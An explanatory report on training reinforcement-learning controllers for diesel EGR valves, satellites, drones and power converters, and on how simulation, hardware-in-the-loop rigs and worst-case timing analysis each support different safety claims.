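# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical embedded controllers: hardware-in-the-loop testing and assurance before deployment

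## Learned controllers, embedded hardware and the stages of testing

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions on a real or simulated machine, scores the results, and adjusts the controller to raise later scores. Researchers have trained controllers this way for diesel engines, aircraft and satellites. In service, such a controller runs on an embedded computer, a small dedicated processor inside the machine. A wrong output can stall an engine, overload a turbocharger or turn a satellite's sensor towards the Sun, so developers test the controller in stages before deployment, replacing simulated parts with real ones as they go. A central stage is hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, in which the real control unit runs against a simulated machine. The stages produce quite different kinds of evidence, and developers need to determine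 which safety claims each kind can support.

### The control loop and the EGR valve

In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller computes a command from it, an actuator carries out the command, and the plant (the machine or process under control) responds. The sensor then measures the response, and the cycle repeats. In a car, the controller is software on an electronic control unit (ECU). *Design and Realization of an Open-Loop Simulator for ICE Control Units* (Gaglio, 2021) describes the engine's ECU, which reads crankshaft speed, fuel-rail pressure, intake air and the accelerator pedal, compares the readings with stored performance maps, and computes the outputs for the actuators.

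One of those actuators is the exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve of a diesel engine, which leads part of the exhaust back into the intake. *Particulate emissions from diesel engines* (Fiebig, Wiartalla and colleagues, 2014) explains that the returned gas raises the heat capacity of the cylinder's contents, so the same combustion heats them less. It also leaves less oxygen for nitrogen to react with and slows the burning. Peak temperature falls, which reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), but the shortage of oxygen makes soot form more easily and burn off less completely. Opening the valve therefore lowers NOx but raises soot, and the controller has to balance the two while the driver keeps changing the load.

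Conventional controllers do this by simple means. A lookup table, or map, holds a target value for each combination of inputs, such as engine speed and injected fuel. A PID controller then moves the valve based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Engine makers still rely on maps because they are straightforward, robust and reliable, according to Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*.

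### What the training program optimises

*Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (Picerno, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes training a network to move the exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve, and the set-up provides a concrete example of each term in reinforcement learning (RL).

The state is what the controller receives at each step: thirteen quantities, among them engine speed, pedal position, coolant temperature, gear, the valve's present position and the boost pressure, which is the pressure of the air from the turbocharger. The action is a valve speed between −50 and +50 percent of travel per second. The policy is the function that turns a state into an action, here a neural network with three layers of sixteen units. That comes to roughly 800 adjustable numbers. The reward scores each step, and for training in pure simulation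 it was

reward = − 0.14 × NOx − 1.42 × soot − 0.00016 × boost shortfall − 0.015 × override − failure penalty

with both pollutants in grams and the shortfall in kilopascals. The override is the gap between the valve speed that the policy requested and the speed that a safety limit allowed. A collapse of the simulation or a software failure in the ECU cost 20 points.

Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards discounted:

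R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Picerno and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9 and, on their hardware rig, had the policy act every 0.2 seconds. Soot emitted two seconds in the future therefore counts about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) as much as soot emitted now, and soot emitted five seconds in the future about 7 percent. The objective covers only the next few seconds, whereas an emissions test totals the grams emitted over an entire drive.

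Because drives and actions vary from run to run, the algorithm works on the expected return J, the average of R over many runs. It estimates how J changes with each number θ in the network and shifts all of them a little in the direction that raises J:

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

where η sets the size of the shift. To find out whether other actions would do better, the program has to try some. This is exploration. The network outputs the mean and the spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the valve speed from that curve instead of always taking the mean. On a running engine, exploration amounts to issuing commands that nobody has checked, which is a good reason to do most of it in simulation or on a rig.

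A reinforcement learning controller normally stops exploring when training ends. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note that a trained control network is typically static and deterministic, so the same observation always yields the same action.

### Why a trained network is harder to assure

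The difficulty of reviewing a learned controller is a bigger problem than randomness in service. Each cell of a lookup table belongs to one operating point, so a reviewer can compare it with its neighbours and ask why an engineer chose that value. A PID controller has three gains, and engineers can work out their effect on stability with long-established methods from control theory. In hand-written code, a reviewer can trace a line back to the requirement that called for it. None of the 800 numbers in the EGR policy corresponds to an operating point or a requirement, so there is no line-by-line specification to review, and changing one number can alter the output across much of the engine's range. Hobbs and colleagues add that such networks can behave unpredictably in novel situations, and that methods for proving their properties still work only for small state spaces and short time horizons.

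Kampmeier and colleagues used residual RL, in which the policy adds a small correction to the output of a conventional controller. To keep the controller readable, after training they computed the network's correction at each grid point of the existing map, added it to the stored value and discarded the network. This loses some precision but gives the engineer an ordinary table to inspect.

A readable table does not address the second difficulty, which is that the reward only approximates what people want from the engine. The law sets emission limits, but the EGR formula above contains none. It counts a gram of soot as about ten grams of NOx and lets the optimiser trade one against the other. The formula also omits torque, which is what the driver notices. It uses the boost shortfall instead, because that was the only indicator of torque available both in simulation and on the rig. The weights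 are also a matter of human judgement, and Picerno and colleagues had to change the NOx weight when a real control unit replaced the simulated one.

Kampmeier and colleagues found a trade-off between NOx and soot in tests with a real control unit and a simulated engine. As successive rounds of training opened the EGR valves further, NOx over the test segment fell from between 3.5 and 4 grams to 1.05 grams, while soot rose to 0.345 grams. The best policy had a reward of −570.6, compared with −574.9 for the reference series calibration, but it emitted slightly more soot. A higher reward therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but the developer still has to check the controller against each requirement separately.

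### What embedded hardware changes

A policy that works on a workstation must also run within the limits of the embedded controller. According to *LExCI* (Andert, 2023), industrial controllers have little physical space, power and cooling, must survive vibration and extreme temperatures, and should cost no more than the task demands. Many also need a real-time operating system, which guarantees that a computation finishes within a fixed time window, because a correct command that reaches an engine late, for example, may be as bad as a wrong one.

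Common RL libraries depend on Python and other software that may take up too much storage on the target device or may not be available for it. Developers usually train on a workstation, convert the network to a more compact format and load only that onto the device. The networks are usually small enough for an embedded processor to evaluate quickly, and Hobbs and colleagues give two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units as typical. After conversion, the program in the vehicle differs from the one that produced the training results, so someone has to show that the two behave alike.

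The policy's commands also have a direct physical effect, and no person reviews them before they reach the valve. Too much recirculated exhaust while the car pulls away from idle can stall the engine. Kampmeier and colleagues describe similar risks with the fresh-air target, which governs how far the EGR valves open. Setting it too low produces soot, loss of power and hotter exhaust, while setting it too high can drive the boost pressure past its target and strain the turbocharger.

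### From simulation to the vehicle

Model-in-the-loop (MIL) testing simulates both the controller and the plant on an ordinary computer. It uses floating-point arithmetic, and *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) treats the results as reference values for later test stages. MIL runs are cheap and fast. The engine simulation of Picerno and colleagues ran at 7.5 times real time, which a rig with real hardware cannot match because its physical valves cannot be sped up in the same way.

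Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing replaces the model of the controller with executable code, often in the fixed-point arithmetic of the eventual processor, but still runs it on an ordinary computer. Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) testing runs the code on the target processor, which exchanges data with the simulated plant. Hobbs and colleagues insist on this exchange. Older processor tests may only feed in inputs and measure timing and memory use, in which case they cannot show how each of the controller's decisions affects the conditions for the next. PIL tests of their satellite pointing controller revealed an error in the calculation of its pointing commands and a need to issue commands less often so that the spacecraft could settle between manoeuvres.

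HIL testing adds the complete control unit, with its drivers, operating system and communications. On a test bench, the controller controls a real plant, such as an engine coupled to a dynamometer, which applies the load the engine would face on the road. Vehicle tests come last.

| Stage | Control software | Processor | Sensors and actuators | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL | Model of the controller | Ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated |
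| SIL | Real code | Ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated |
| PIL | Real code | Real | Simulated, exchanged as data | Simulated |
| HIL | Real code | Real, in the complete control unit | Real electrical signals, some real actuators | Simulated in real time |
| Test bench | Real code | Real | Real | Real engine, simulated road load |
| Vehicle | Real code | Real | Real | Real |

Actual test setups do not always fit the table's rows neatly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, reserves the term HIL for tests in which the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem runs its final software. It also defines an intermediate form, vehicle-in-the-loop, which puts a real vehicle into a virtual environment. Researchers use the labels more loosely. The rig of Picerno and colleagues contained a production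 ECU, but the policy ran on the simulator and adjusted the ECU's set points from outside. Kampmeier and colleagues ran their policy on a small computer beside the ECU, since manufacturers generally do not give outsiders unrestricted access to their units. Results from either rig are evidence of how a policy works with a real control unit, but they provide little evidence of whether the same policy would meet its deadlines running inside one.

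Each stage is also slower and more expensive than the last, so teams run fewer tests as realism increases. Before flight, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of tests in simple simulation, ten with the processor in the loop and eight with the hardware. Eight runs are too few to search for rare combinations of conditions, but they can reveal a mistake that simulation left out, such as a wrong assumption about an interface.

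Testing in small steps makes such mistakes easier to locate. *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) describes a satellite rig that splits the HIL stage into three steps and removes a simulated component only after its hardware counterpart has behaved like the model. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes an aviation software process that reuses the MIL test cases on the HIL rig and changes only the interface. If a case passes in simulation but fails on the rig, the engineer can look for the cause in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

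### How a rig stands in for an engine

An ECU interacts with the engine only through its connector pins, as voltages, currents, resistances and messages on a data bus. A rig that reproduces all of these in step with a simulated engine gives the ECU the same electrical conditions as a car would. *DSP-Based Automotive Sensor Signal Generation for Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (1994) already describes a computer that reads the ECU's actuator outputs and returns the matching sensor signals, and it identifies generating those signals as the hard part.

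*Low Cost, Educational Internal Combustion Engine Electronic Control Unit Hardware-in-the-Loop* (Karaman and Guvenc, 2020) describes rigs built for the commercial ECU of a six-cylinder diesel engine. The engine's crankshaft sensor faces a wheel with sixty evenly spaced tooth positions, two of them empty, so each revolution gives 58 pulses and a gap. The ECU derives engine speed from the pulses and uses the gap as its index mark. A second sensor, on the camshaft, gives one pulse per cylinder and an extra one for indexing. The camshaft turns once for every two turns of the crankshaft, so the ECU can use its signal to determine which stroke each cylinder is in. The rigs store both waveforms as functions of crank angle and play them back at the speed set by the engine model.

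Playback has to be fast because at 5,400 revolutions per minute a tooth position passes every 185 microseconds. Engine models in car rigs typically advance in steps of one millisecond, according to *Development and Testing of Automotive Ethernet-Networks together in one Tool* (2014), so about five positions pass during each step. Karaman and Guvenc used a dedicated circuit in one of their rigs to produce the pulses without waiting for the model. A cheaper output card, limited to 10,000 samples per second, reached only 2,500 revolutions per minute, at which it had four samples per tooth.

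The other signals are slower but more varied. The rig of Picerno and colleagues imitates sensors with digital and analogue voltages, switched pulses of varying width, and adjustable resistances for sensors whose resistance the ECU measures. A separate board imitates the lambda sensor, which measures oxygen in the exhaust. The ECU receives gear changes and vehicle speed as messages on the vehicle's data bus. The rig also has to send the messages of the car's missing control units, with the right content and timing, which engineers call rest-bus simulation.

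In the opposite direction, the ECU drives real fuel injectors on the rig. The rig measures the current through them to detect when each injection begins and ends. A real throttle plate moves, and a converter reads its position. These measurements go into the engine model, which computes the air flow, torque, NOx, soot and new engine speed. The next crankshaft pulses come at the new speed, which closes the loop.

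A rig can test a controller in open loop, without feeding the controller's outputs back into the simulation. Gaglio built a simulator that plays the crankshaft and camshaft signals at a speed set with a knob, regardless of what the ECU does. A real ECU connected to it correctly read 1,000 and 1,800 revolutions per minute. Open-loop testing is enough to check whether an ECU reads a sensor correctly, but it is not enough for a policy, because every action the policy takes alters the states it will face next.

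Rigs also make it easy to simulate faults. Karaman and Guvenc deleted the 27th crankshaft pulse, as if a tooth had snapped off the wheel, and the ECU computed a slightly wrong speed. When they distorted a pulse with noise, the ECU registered a fault. Doing the same on a real engine would mean damaging the wheel or the sensor. However, the engine on the rig is simulated by equations. Picerno and colleagues validated their model against measurements from a real engine and vehicle, but it cannot represent ageing components. If its soot equation is inaccurate for a worn engine, the soot figure will also be inaccurate, even though the ECU is real.

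### Verification, validation, assurance and guarantee

Verification means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation means checking whether it does what its users need in actual use. Suppose a requirement limits how far the EGR valve may open while the car pulls away. HIL test cases can verify this for the launches they contain. Validation would then check whether the limit is low enough for an old engine on a cold mountain road, and the rig can help with this only to the extent that its engine model is accurate under those conditions.

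Simulations must themselves be verified and validated. The Commission's regulation defines verifying a simulation model as determining how far it complies with its own specifications, and validating it as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. A HIL campaign can therefore help validate the controller only if its plant model has been validated first. With RL, the requirements must also exist separately from the reward, because otherwise the test only measures again what the training maximised.

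Assurance is the task of justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers may present this justification in an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim to its evidence. A formal guarantee is narrower and stronger. It is a mathematical proof that a property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions.

The EGR policy offers a small example of such a proof. Its last step passes the network's output through a hyperbolic tangent, whose values always lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 50 percent per second. The requested valve speed therefore stays within 50 percent per second in either direction for every possible input, provided that the code computes the function correctly. No number of test drives could establish that for every input. The proof does not show whether the engine will stall, however. A thousand simulated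 launches without a stall would provide direct evidence on that question, but only for those launches and that engine model. Each piece of evidence therefore has to be judged by the claim it supports, the machine it concerns and the conditions under which it holds.

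## Hardware-in-the-loop experiments: what a real control unit reveals

Picerno and colleagues, a group led from RWTH Aachen University, trained an exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) policy first in pure simulation and then on a rig with a production control unit. They knew of no earlier powertrain work in which a policy trained in simulation had continued training with real hardware. Both stages used the same simulated engine, so a change in the policy's behaviour on the rig must come from the control unit, the valves, the signals or the delays between them. For the same reason, an error in the engine model can go unnoticed in both stages.

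### The rig and the task

The rig included the production ECU and a real turbocharger, throttle valves and fuel injectors, but it burned no fuel. The simulated vehicle was a mid-size car with a 2.0-litre diesel engine. The mean-value engine model tracked average pressures, flows and torque, but not individual combustion events. It combined physical equations with calibrated maps and accounted for changes in coolant temperature, outside conditions and fuel type.

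The pure simulations used a simplified model of the ECU, which converted a NOx target into a target for cylinder oxygen and adjusted the valves to reach it. This model was the reference for every simulation result, whereas the reference on the rig was the real ECU's own EGR function. In both stages, the group switched off the engine's second, low-pressure EGR path. Engineers presumably calibrated the production software for both paths, so the real ECU may have performed worse in this comparison than it would with both available.

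Four of the policy's thirteen inputs were the changes in engine speed, pedal position, boost pressure and boost target since the previous step, which let the network distinguish rising values from falling ones. The group found that one decision every 0.2 seconds was a good compromise between control quality and the amount of data needed. The group had the policy set the valve's speed rather than its position, so that random exploration would be less likely to destabilise the simulation. At full speed, one decision could move the valve by a tenth of its range. The safety limit could overrule the policy while the car pulled away from idle.

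The reward penalised NOx and soot, but none of the policy's thirteen inputs measures either. The policy reproduces valve movements that coincided with low emissions in training, and it has no input that would show that an engine was producing more soot than the model predicted.

### Training on hardware

The group trained with an early version of LExCI, which Badalian, Koch and colleagues describe in its later, open-source form. The software divides the work between a master program, which runs the learning algorithm on a workstation, and a program called the minion, which operates the rig. One training cycle runs as follows:

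1. The master converts the current network to a compact format and sends it to the minion, together with the number of steps to record.
2. The minion overwrites the network on the target device and starts the test drives.
3. The device records each state, action and reward while the policy explores.
4. The minion collects these records, processes them and returns them to the master.
5. The master updates the network and starts the next cycle.

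At intervals, the master also starts a validation drive in which the policy uses the mean of its bell curve instead of a random draw, so that results from different cycles can be compared.

Such a chain of programs could distort the training, for example by scaling an input wrongly. Badalian and colleagues checked for this with a standard task, swinging a one-metre pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. They trained with two learning algorithms on each of three targets: a Python program, a Simulink model, and a prototyping computer of the kind car makers use. Training progressed similarly on all three, and about as well as when the underlying RL library ran without LExCI. The pendulum was simulated even on the prototyping computer, so the experiment tested the software chain but not control of a real plant.

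In the EGR study, a cycle had 9,200 steps, or about half an hour of driving. The simulated drives were random five-minute segments of the WLTC, the speed profile used in emissions approval. Based on the published training times, each cycle took about 16 minutes in simulation and a little over an hour on the rig.

With rig time so expensive, the group chose its learning algorithm in simulation. One candidate, DDPG, can reuse old data, which usually reduces the amount of driving required. The other, PPO, learns only from data that the current policy has just produced, and limits how much each update can change the policy. For each recorded action it computes the ratio ρ of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises

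min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × Â)

where Â estimates how much better the action was than the policy's usual choice, and "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an update has made a good action 20 percent more likely, pushing its probability higher earns nothing further.

PPO needed 36 cycles on average to come within 5 percent of its best reward, and DDPG needed 114. The best reward varied about four times as much between DDPG runs as between PPO runs. NOx was 7.7 percent lower and soot 26 percent lower with the best PPO policy than with the modelled ECU, so the group chose PPO for the rig.

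### What changed on the rig

Picerno and colleagues trained a policy for 150 cycles in simulation, then ran it on the rig without further training. NOx emissions were 23 percent lower than with the real ECU, but soot emissions were 30 percent higher. In simulation, training had reduced both pollutants.

The group attributes the larger deviations on the rig to hardware effects such as delays and imperfect valve movement. It also notes that the production software differs from the simplified controller used in simulation, which means the reference for comparison changed too. If the real ECU limits soot better than its model, a policy could emit as much soot as before and still look worse. Because the study reports these results only as percentages of the two references, readers cannot determine how much of the 30 percent each cause explains.

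More training on the rig raised the reward slightly but did not restore the balance between the pollutants, so the reward itself had to change. The group ran five trainings with NOx weights between 0.215 and 0.40, each starting from the same simulation-trained policy with the other weights unchanged, and settled on 0.38. The study describes the NOx penalty on the rig as higher than in simulation. A higher NOx penalty is an odd remedy for a policy whose problem was soot, and the study does not explain it. The study also gives the weights for the two stages in different units, so the size of the change is unclear.

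Reward weights tuned against a modelled ECU did not carry over to the real one. A developer who tested only in simulation would have recorded a large cut in soot, but on the rig the same policy produced far more soot than the controller it was meant to replace.

With the new weight, the group continued training four policies pretrained in simulation for different lengths of time, and trained a fifth entirely on the rig.

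| Training cycles in simulation | Rig hours to best reward | Best reward | NOx against real ECU | Soot against real ECU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | −28.31 | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| 25 | 205 | −27.98 | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| 120 | 156 | −27.66 | −2.5% | −5.9% |
| 150 | 32 | −27.86 | −0.1% | −5.8% |
| 180 | 134 | −27.69 | −1.0% | −9.0% |

All five policies produced less NOx and soot than the real ECU, but the improvements were much smaller than in simulation. The policy that trained fastest on the rig cut NOx by 0.1 percent and soot by 5.8 percent. The corresponding reductions in simulation were 7.7 and 26 percent, though against a different and possibly weaker reference.

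The study's main result is that preparing the policy in simulation reduced rig time from 189 hours to 32, a factor of 5.9. The simulated training took another 40 hours, so total time fell from 189 hours to 72, a factor of 2.6. The reduction in rig time matters most to a laboratory with one rig and many computers. Neither factor includes the trial runs with NOx weights that the group rejected.

The factor of 5.9 is also the most favourable of four results. The policy with 180 simulated cycles had trained for longer in simulation but still needed 134 hours on the rig, and the one with only 25 cycles took longer than a policy trained from scratch. The best rewards of all five policies lie within about 2 percent of each other, so small fluctuations can determine the cycle in which a policy peaks. The study reports only one training run on the rig for each starting point. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain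 Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more reliable experimental design for a different powertrain problem, in which the researchers trained five policies per method from different random seeds, ran all five on a real test bench and reported the spread. The Aachen figures show that preparation in simulation can save a great deal of rig time, but without such repeats they are a poor basis for predicting how much it will save on the next project.

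The validation drives also show how the policies achieved their results. The policies learned to open the EGR valve further at idle than the production software did, which did not disturb the following launch. During some accelerations and while coasting, they recirculated less exhaust, which reduced soot but increased NOx. Average boost pressure over the cycle stayed within 0.6 percent of the reference, and fuel consumption fell by up to 3 percent.

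The group has since trained a policy for the variable-geometry turbocharger in the same set-up. Badalian and colleagues report that it cut NOx by 4 percent and soot by 10 percent. For their 2026 calibration study, Kampmeier and colleagues used a version of LExCI that can access an ECU directly through a standard calibration protocol.

### Which findings depend on the engine model

The rig provides direct evidence about everything on the controller's side of the simulated engine. The production software accepted the policy's set points, the valves lagged behind their commands, and the signals arrived with real delays, yet the policy still kept the simulated car at its intended speed. The rig did not test the network's timing on the ECU's own processor, because the network ran on the simulator.

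*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) compares several versions of a control policy for a small unmanned vessel that collects floating waste. Each version was trained with a different error in the simulation, then tested on the water. A modest delay in the position signal made no significant difference. Leaving out the limit on how quickly the thrusters can change their output made the boat oscillate and did the most damage to efficiency, stability and success, especially in combination with the delay. A rig with real actuators can expose this kind of mistake before tests on the water.

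The NOx and soot figures in the Aachen results, however, all come from the same engine model, both in simulation and on the rig. That model also supplied the emissions terms in the reward throughout training. If its soot equation is wrong, the policy learns from the error in simulation and on the rig, and the same error then inflates its score in the final test.

Comparing two controllers on the same model removes some of this error but not all of it. Suppose the model's soot figure is wrong by a fraction e_P at the valve positions that the policy chooses, and by e_R at those the reference chooses. Then

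predicted soot ratio = true soot ratio × (1 + e_P) / (1 + e_R)

If the two errors are equal, they cancel. If the model underestimates the policy's emissions by 3 percent and overestimates the reference's by 3 percent, the last factor is 0.97/1.03, or about 0.942. Two controllers with identical real emissions would then appear to differ by 5.8 percent, which equals the fastest policy's entire soot advantage. A far smaller error would erase the 0.1 percent NOx advantage.

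The errors are likely to differ. Training searches for valve movements that score well, including those that do so because the model underestimates soot. The policies also behaved differently from the production ECU at idle, during gear changes and while coasting. If most of the measurements behind the model came from an engine under conventional control, the model had less data for the conditions in which the policies operated.

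The model leaves out ageing, and the rig has only one set of valves and injectors. The results therefore do not show how the policy would perform with other specimens of these parts or after 150,000 kilometres.

In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) combined RL with human demonstrations to train a policy that regains control of a car whose rear wheels have lost grip while steering around obstacles. In pure simulation, the policy succeeded in 409 of 500 trials (81.8 percent). In all but four of the failures, an obstacle completely blocked the car's path. For the HIL test, a motor turned a physical steering wheel as the policy commanded, and the simulator used the wheel's measured angle. The policy succeeded in 391 of 500 trials (78.2 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the real steering hardware had little or no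 effect on the policy's success rate.

Lee and Kong then varied the simulated car and road without retraining, running 100 trials per setting. Success fell to 74 percent when the car was 20 percent heavier. It fell to 37 percent when the road had 20 percent less friction, because the tyres could no longer produce enough sideways force even at full counter-steer. The HIL trials had used the same friction value as training. If that value had been too high for the real road, none of the 500 HIL trials would have revealed the problem. Lee and Kong name variations in tyre-road friction as a remaining gap and call for tests with real vehicles.

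### How developers validate a plant model

Trust in a HIL result therefore depends on the evidence for the plant model. Engineers validate the model by giving it and the real machine the same inputs and checking whether the outputs agree within a tolerance. The procedure for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a well-developed example. Riedmaier, Nesensohn and colleagues explain in *Validation of X-in-the-Loop Approaches for Virtual Homologation of Automated Driving Functions* that a United Nations regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation for variants of a vehicle type only if they have physically tested a vehicle of that type.

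The validation has two steps, each with its own international standard. Engineers first compare the car and the model in steady circular driving without the stability controller. Steering angle, sideslip and roll must fall within set boundaries. They then add the controller and perform an abrupt swerve, comparing values such as the car's rate of rotation at fixed times after the steering input ends. They test without the controller first because a feedback controller compensates for disturbances, including some caused by a faulty model, and might therefore hide the model's errors.

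A simulation can match real hardware more easily at steady state than while conditions are changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports that in drone experiments, every controller still settled exactly on its target after moving from simulation to real flight, but a tracking error that gives more weight to late deviations grew by 35 to 60 percent. An EGR valve must balance two pollutants while the driver keeps changing the load, so validating a model only at steady operating points would miss much of what matters.

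Riedmaier and colleagues also ran their own validation, for a controller that keeps a car at a set distance behind another. They drove a Kia Soul on a proving ground and recorded the movements of the car in front. They then replayed the recordings to the same Kia on a chassis dynamometer, where the wheels turn rollers, and to a simulated Kia. To keep the comparison fair, they had fitted the simulated car to separate measurements made without the distance controller.

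Five initial runs of the same drive on the dynamometer showed how much the rig itself varied. Speeds in these runs correlated at 0.999 or better, and the remaining differences came largely from the automatic gearbox, which did not always shift at the same moment. Speed on the proving ground had a correlation of 0.9994 with speed on the dynamometer and 0.9974 with speed in pure simulation. Both the dynamometer and simulation traces stayed within a tolerance of 2 km/h and one second, taken from emissions-testing rules.

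These figures are less impressive than they sound. A correlation stays the same if one trace is shifted by a constant amount or scaled by a fixed percentage, so the researchers also compared average speeds. A distance controller also pulls every version of the car towards the speed of the vehicle in front, so the traces would look alike even with a mediocre model. The distance between the cars is more revealing. Its standard deviation between simulation and proving ground peaked at 1.46 metres, which for a pair of traces means a difference of about two metres. The researchers traced the deviations to the braking robot, the pedal response and delays. Their model omitted several effects, including turbocharger behaviour and the gearbox's shift strategy.

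The validation covered four scenarios, each with one car following another from a standstill. It supports using the model for similar manoeuvres at similar speeds, but not for emergency braking on ice or for any claim about emissions, since nobody compared those.

The same reasoning applies to the Aachen engine model. The validation data came from an engine test bench and a chassis dynamometer, and Picerno and colleagues refer to earlier work for the details. They give no error figure for NOx or soot. Their claim that the fastest policy emits 5.8 percent less soot than the production software is supported only if the model's soot error differs by much less than 5.8 percent between the two controllers' valve positions, including during rapid changes of load. Reproducing the policy's valve movements on a real engine and measuring the exhaust would test this directly. Until then, the emissions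 results remain predictions, unlike the findings about delays, valves and ECU software, which were observed.

### Power converters and drones

Experiments in power electronics divide the real and simulated parts in much the same way. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers*, trained a policy for the rectifiers of a Chinese high-speed train, which convert alternating current from the overhead line into direct current at 3,600 volts. One network replaced all the conventional controllers in the circuit's control loops. In simulated steady running, it reduced the voltage overshoot from 85 to 7 percent and the settling time from 1.8 to 0.7 seconds.

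For the HIL test, Liu and colleagues loaded the network onto a separate signal-processing chip and connected it by analogue voltages to a real-time simulation of the train's circuit. To limit the load on the chip, they had it compute two modulation signals instead of the eight switching pulses. The policy kept the voltage steady through simulated climbs, descents and breaks in the power supply, whereas the voltage fluctuated under the conventional controller. The study presents these results as waveforms without numerical values, so readers cannot tell whether the advantage shrank between simulation and the rig, as it did in Aachen. Like the Aachen test, this one depends on a plant model. The voltage remained stable when the researchers varied the transformer's inductance and the circuit's capacitance by 10 percent, but they tested these variations only in simulation.

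A real-time simulator may be too slow for a power converter's circuit. *A Modulation Strategy for Bidirectional Integrated Onboard and Wireless EV Charging* (2026) describes a HIL test of a conventional controller for an electric-car charger. To fit the circuit onto the simulator, the researchers cut the switching frequencies to a quarter and made the inductances and capacitances four times as large, which leaves the impedances unchanged. The charger still tracked its power target of 7.4 kilowatts, but the rig produced artefacts that the researchers attribute to the simulator. Because the controller on such a rig is more realistic than in offline simulation but the plant is less realistic, a discrepancy between offline and HIL results may come from the rig.

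Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, reversed the usual HIL arrangement by flying a real drone while a computer supplied simulated depth images of the gates and obstacles. The policy combined these images with the drone's position, speed and orientation to set thrust and rotation rates. Motors, air resistance and delays were real, so the tests would expose an error in the flight model, unlike the engine study, where a model error could go unnoticed. They could still miss an error in the simulated camera. The policy completed every lap on three courses, both in the HIL tests and in flights with a real camera and real obstacles. Its top speed was 10 metres per second in the HIL tests and 8 in the real-camera flights. The drop is consistent with real depth images being harder to use than simulated ones, though other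 differences between the two settings could also explain it.

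## Tests on the target processor: timing, number formats and hardware faults

The Aachen experiments did not establish whether a control unit's own processor could compute each action correctly and on time. Developers convert the trained network into code to run the policy on this small chip. The conversion keeps the network's layers but changes how long each decision takes and how numbers are rounded. The chip can also develop hardware faults, which training in simulation usually leaves out.

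### Measured and worst-case execution time

A control program has to deliver each command before a deadline. The simplest check is to run the program thousands of times on the target chip and record the longest running time. This figure may be too low, because a rare combination of interrupts, memory delays and branches in the code that never came up in the test could take longer.

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest the program could take on the target processor. Engineers use static analysis to calculate an upper bound on it without running the program. The analysis tool reads the compiled code, calculates how often each loop can repeat, assigns every instruction its slowest time and adds up the longest path. The bound holds if the tool's model of the processor is correct. It is usually well above any measured time, because the slowest cases rarely coincide. Simple neural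 networks suit this analysis because they perform the same multiplications and additions for every input.

Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid obtained both figures for a satellite controller. In *Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the real-time attitude control* (2025), they trained a policy on a simulation of UPMSat-2, a 50-kilogram satellite launched in 2020. The satellite turns by running current through three coils, which push against the Earth's magnetic field. It should rotate about its Z axis at 0.1 radians per second, roughly one turn a minute.

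Each control cycle lasts two seconds. The satellite reads the magnetic field five times in the first second, and the controller then has 100 milliseconds to choose a command. The coils run for up to 500 milliseconds, then pause for at least half a second so that leftover magnetism does not disturb the next readings. Mistimed commands could set the satellite spinning and cause the mission to fail.

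The network has nine inputs, hidden layers of 400, 256, 200 and 200 units, and 125 outputs. Each of the three coils has five possible settings, and each output stands for one combination of them. The network has about 223,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 800 in the EGR policy. The group ran it on an STM32F407 board, which has a 168-megahertz ARM Cortex-M4 processor, and connected the board to the simulated satellite through a serial cable.

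Static analysis gave a longest path of 12,421,975 processor cycles, or 73.9 milliseconds. Over thousands of runs on the board, the group measured an "average maximum" of 9.72 milliseconds, but it is unclear from that term whether any single run took longer. Both figures meet the deadline, but only the one from static analysis supports a claim about runs that were not measured.

Even that claim covers only the network. The deadline applies to the response time, which includes any waiting while the processor does other work. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues assumed that the two other tasks on the board, temperature readings and communication with the ground, never delayed the controller. Interruptions from full flight software would have to fit into the remaining 26 milliseconds. The group plans a complete analysis for the successor satellite, UPMSat-3.

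The group also found that the executable took up about 370 kilobytes, well within the 2 megabytes on UPMSat-2. However, 223,000 numbers at four bytes each would need about 890 kilobytes, and the group does not explain the discrepancy. A MATLAB tool generated the C code under the MISRA rules, which restrict unsafe programming practices. The largest file has 43,303 lines, whereas a European space handbook suggests 50 to 75. Only 42 of its lines are statements, so most of the rest is presumably stored weights. The group notes that the code generator would also have to be qualified for use in a safety system.

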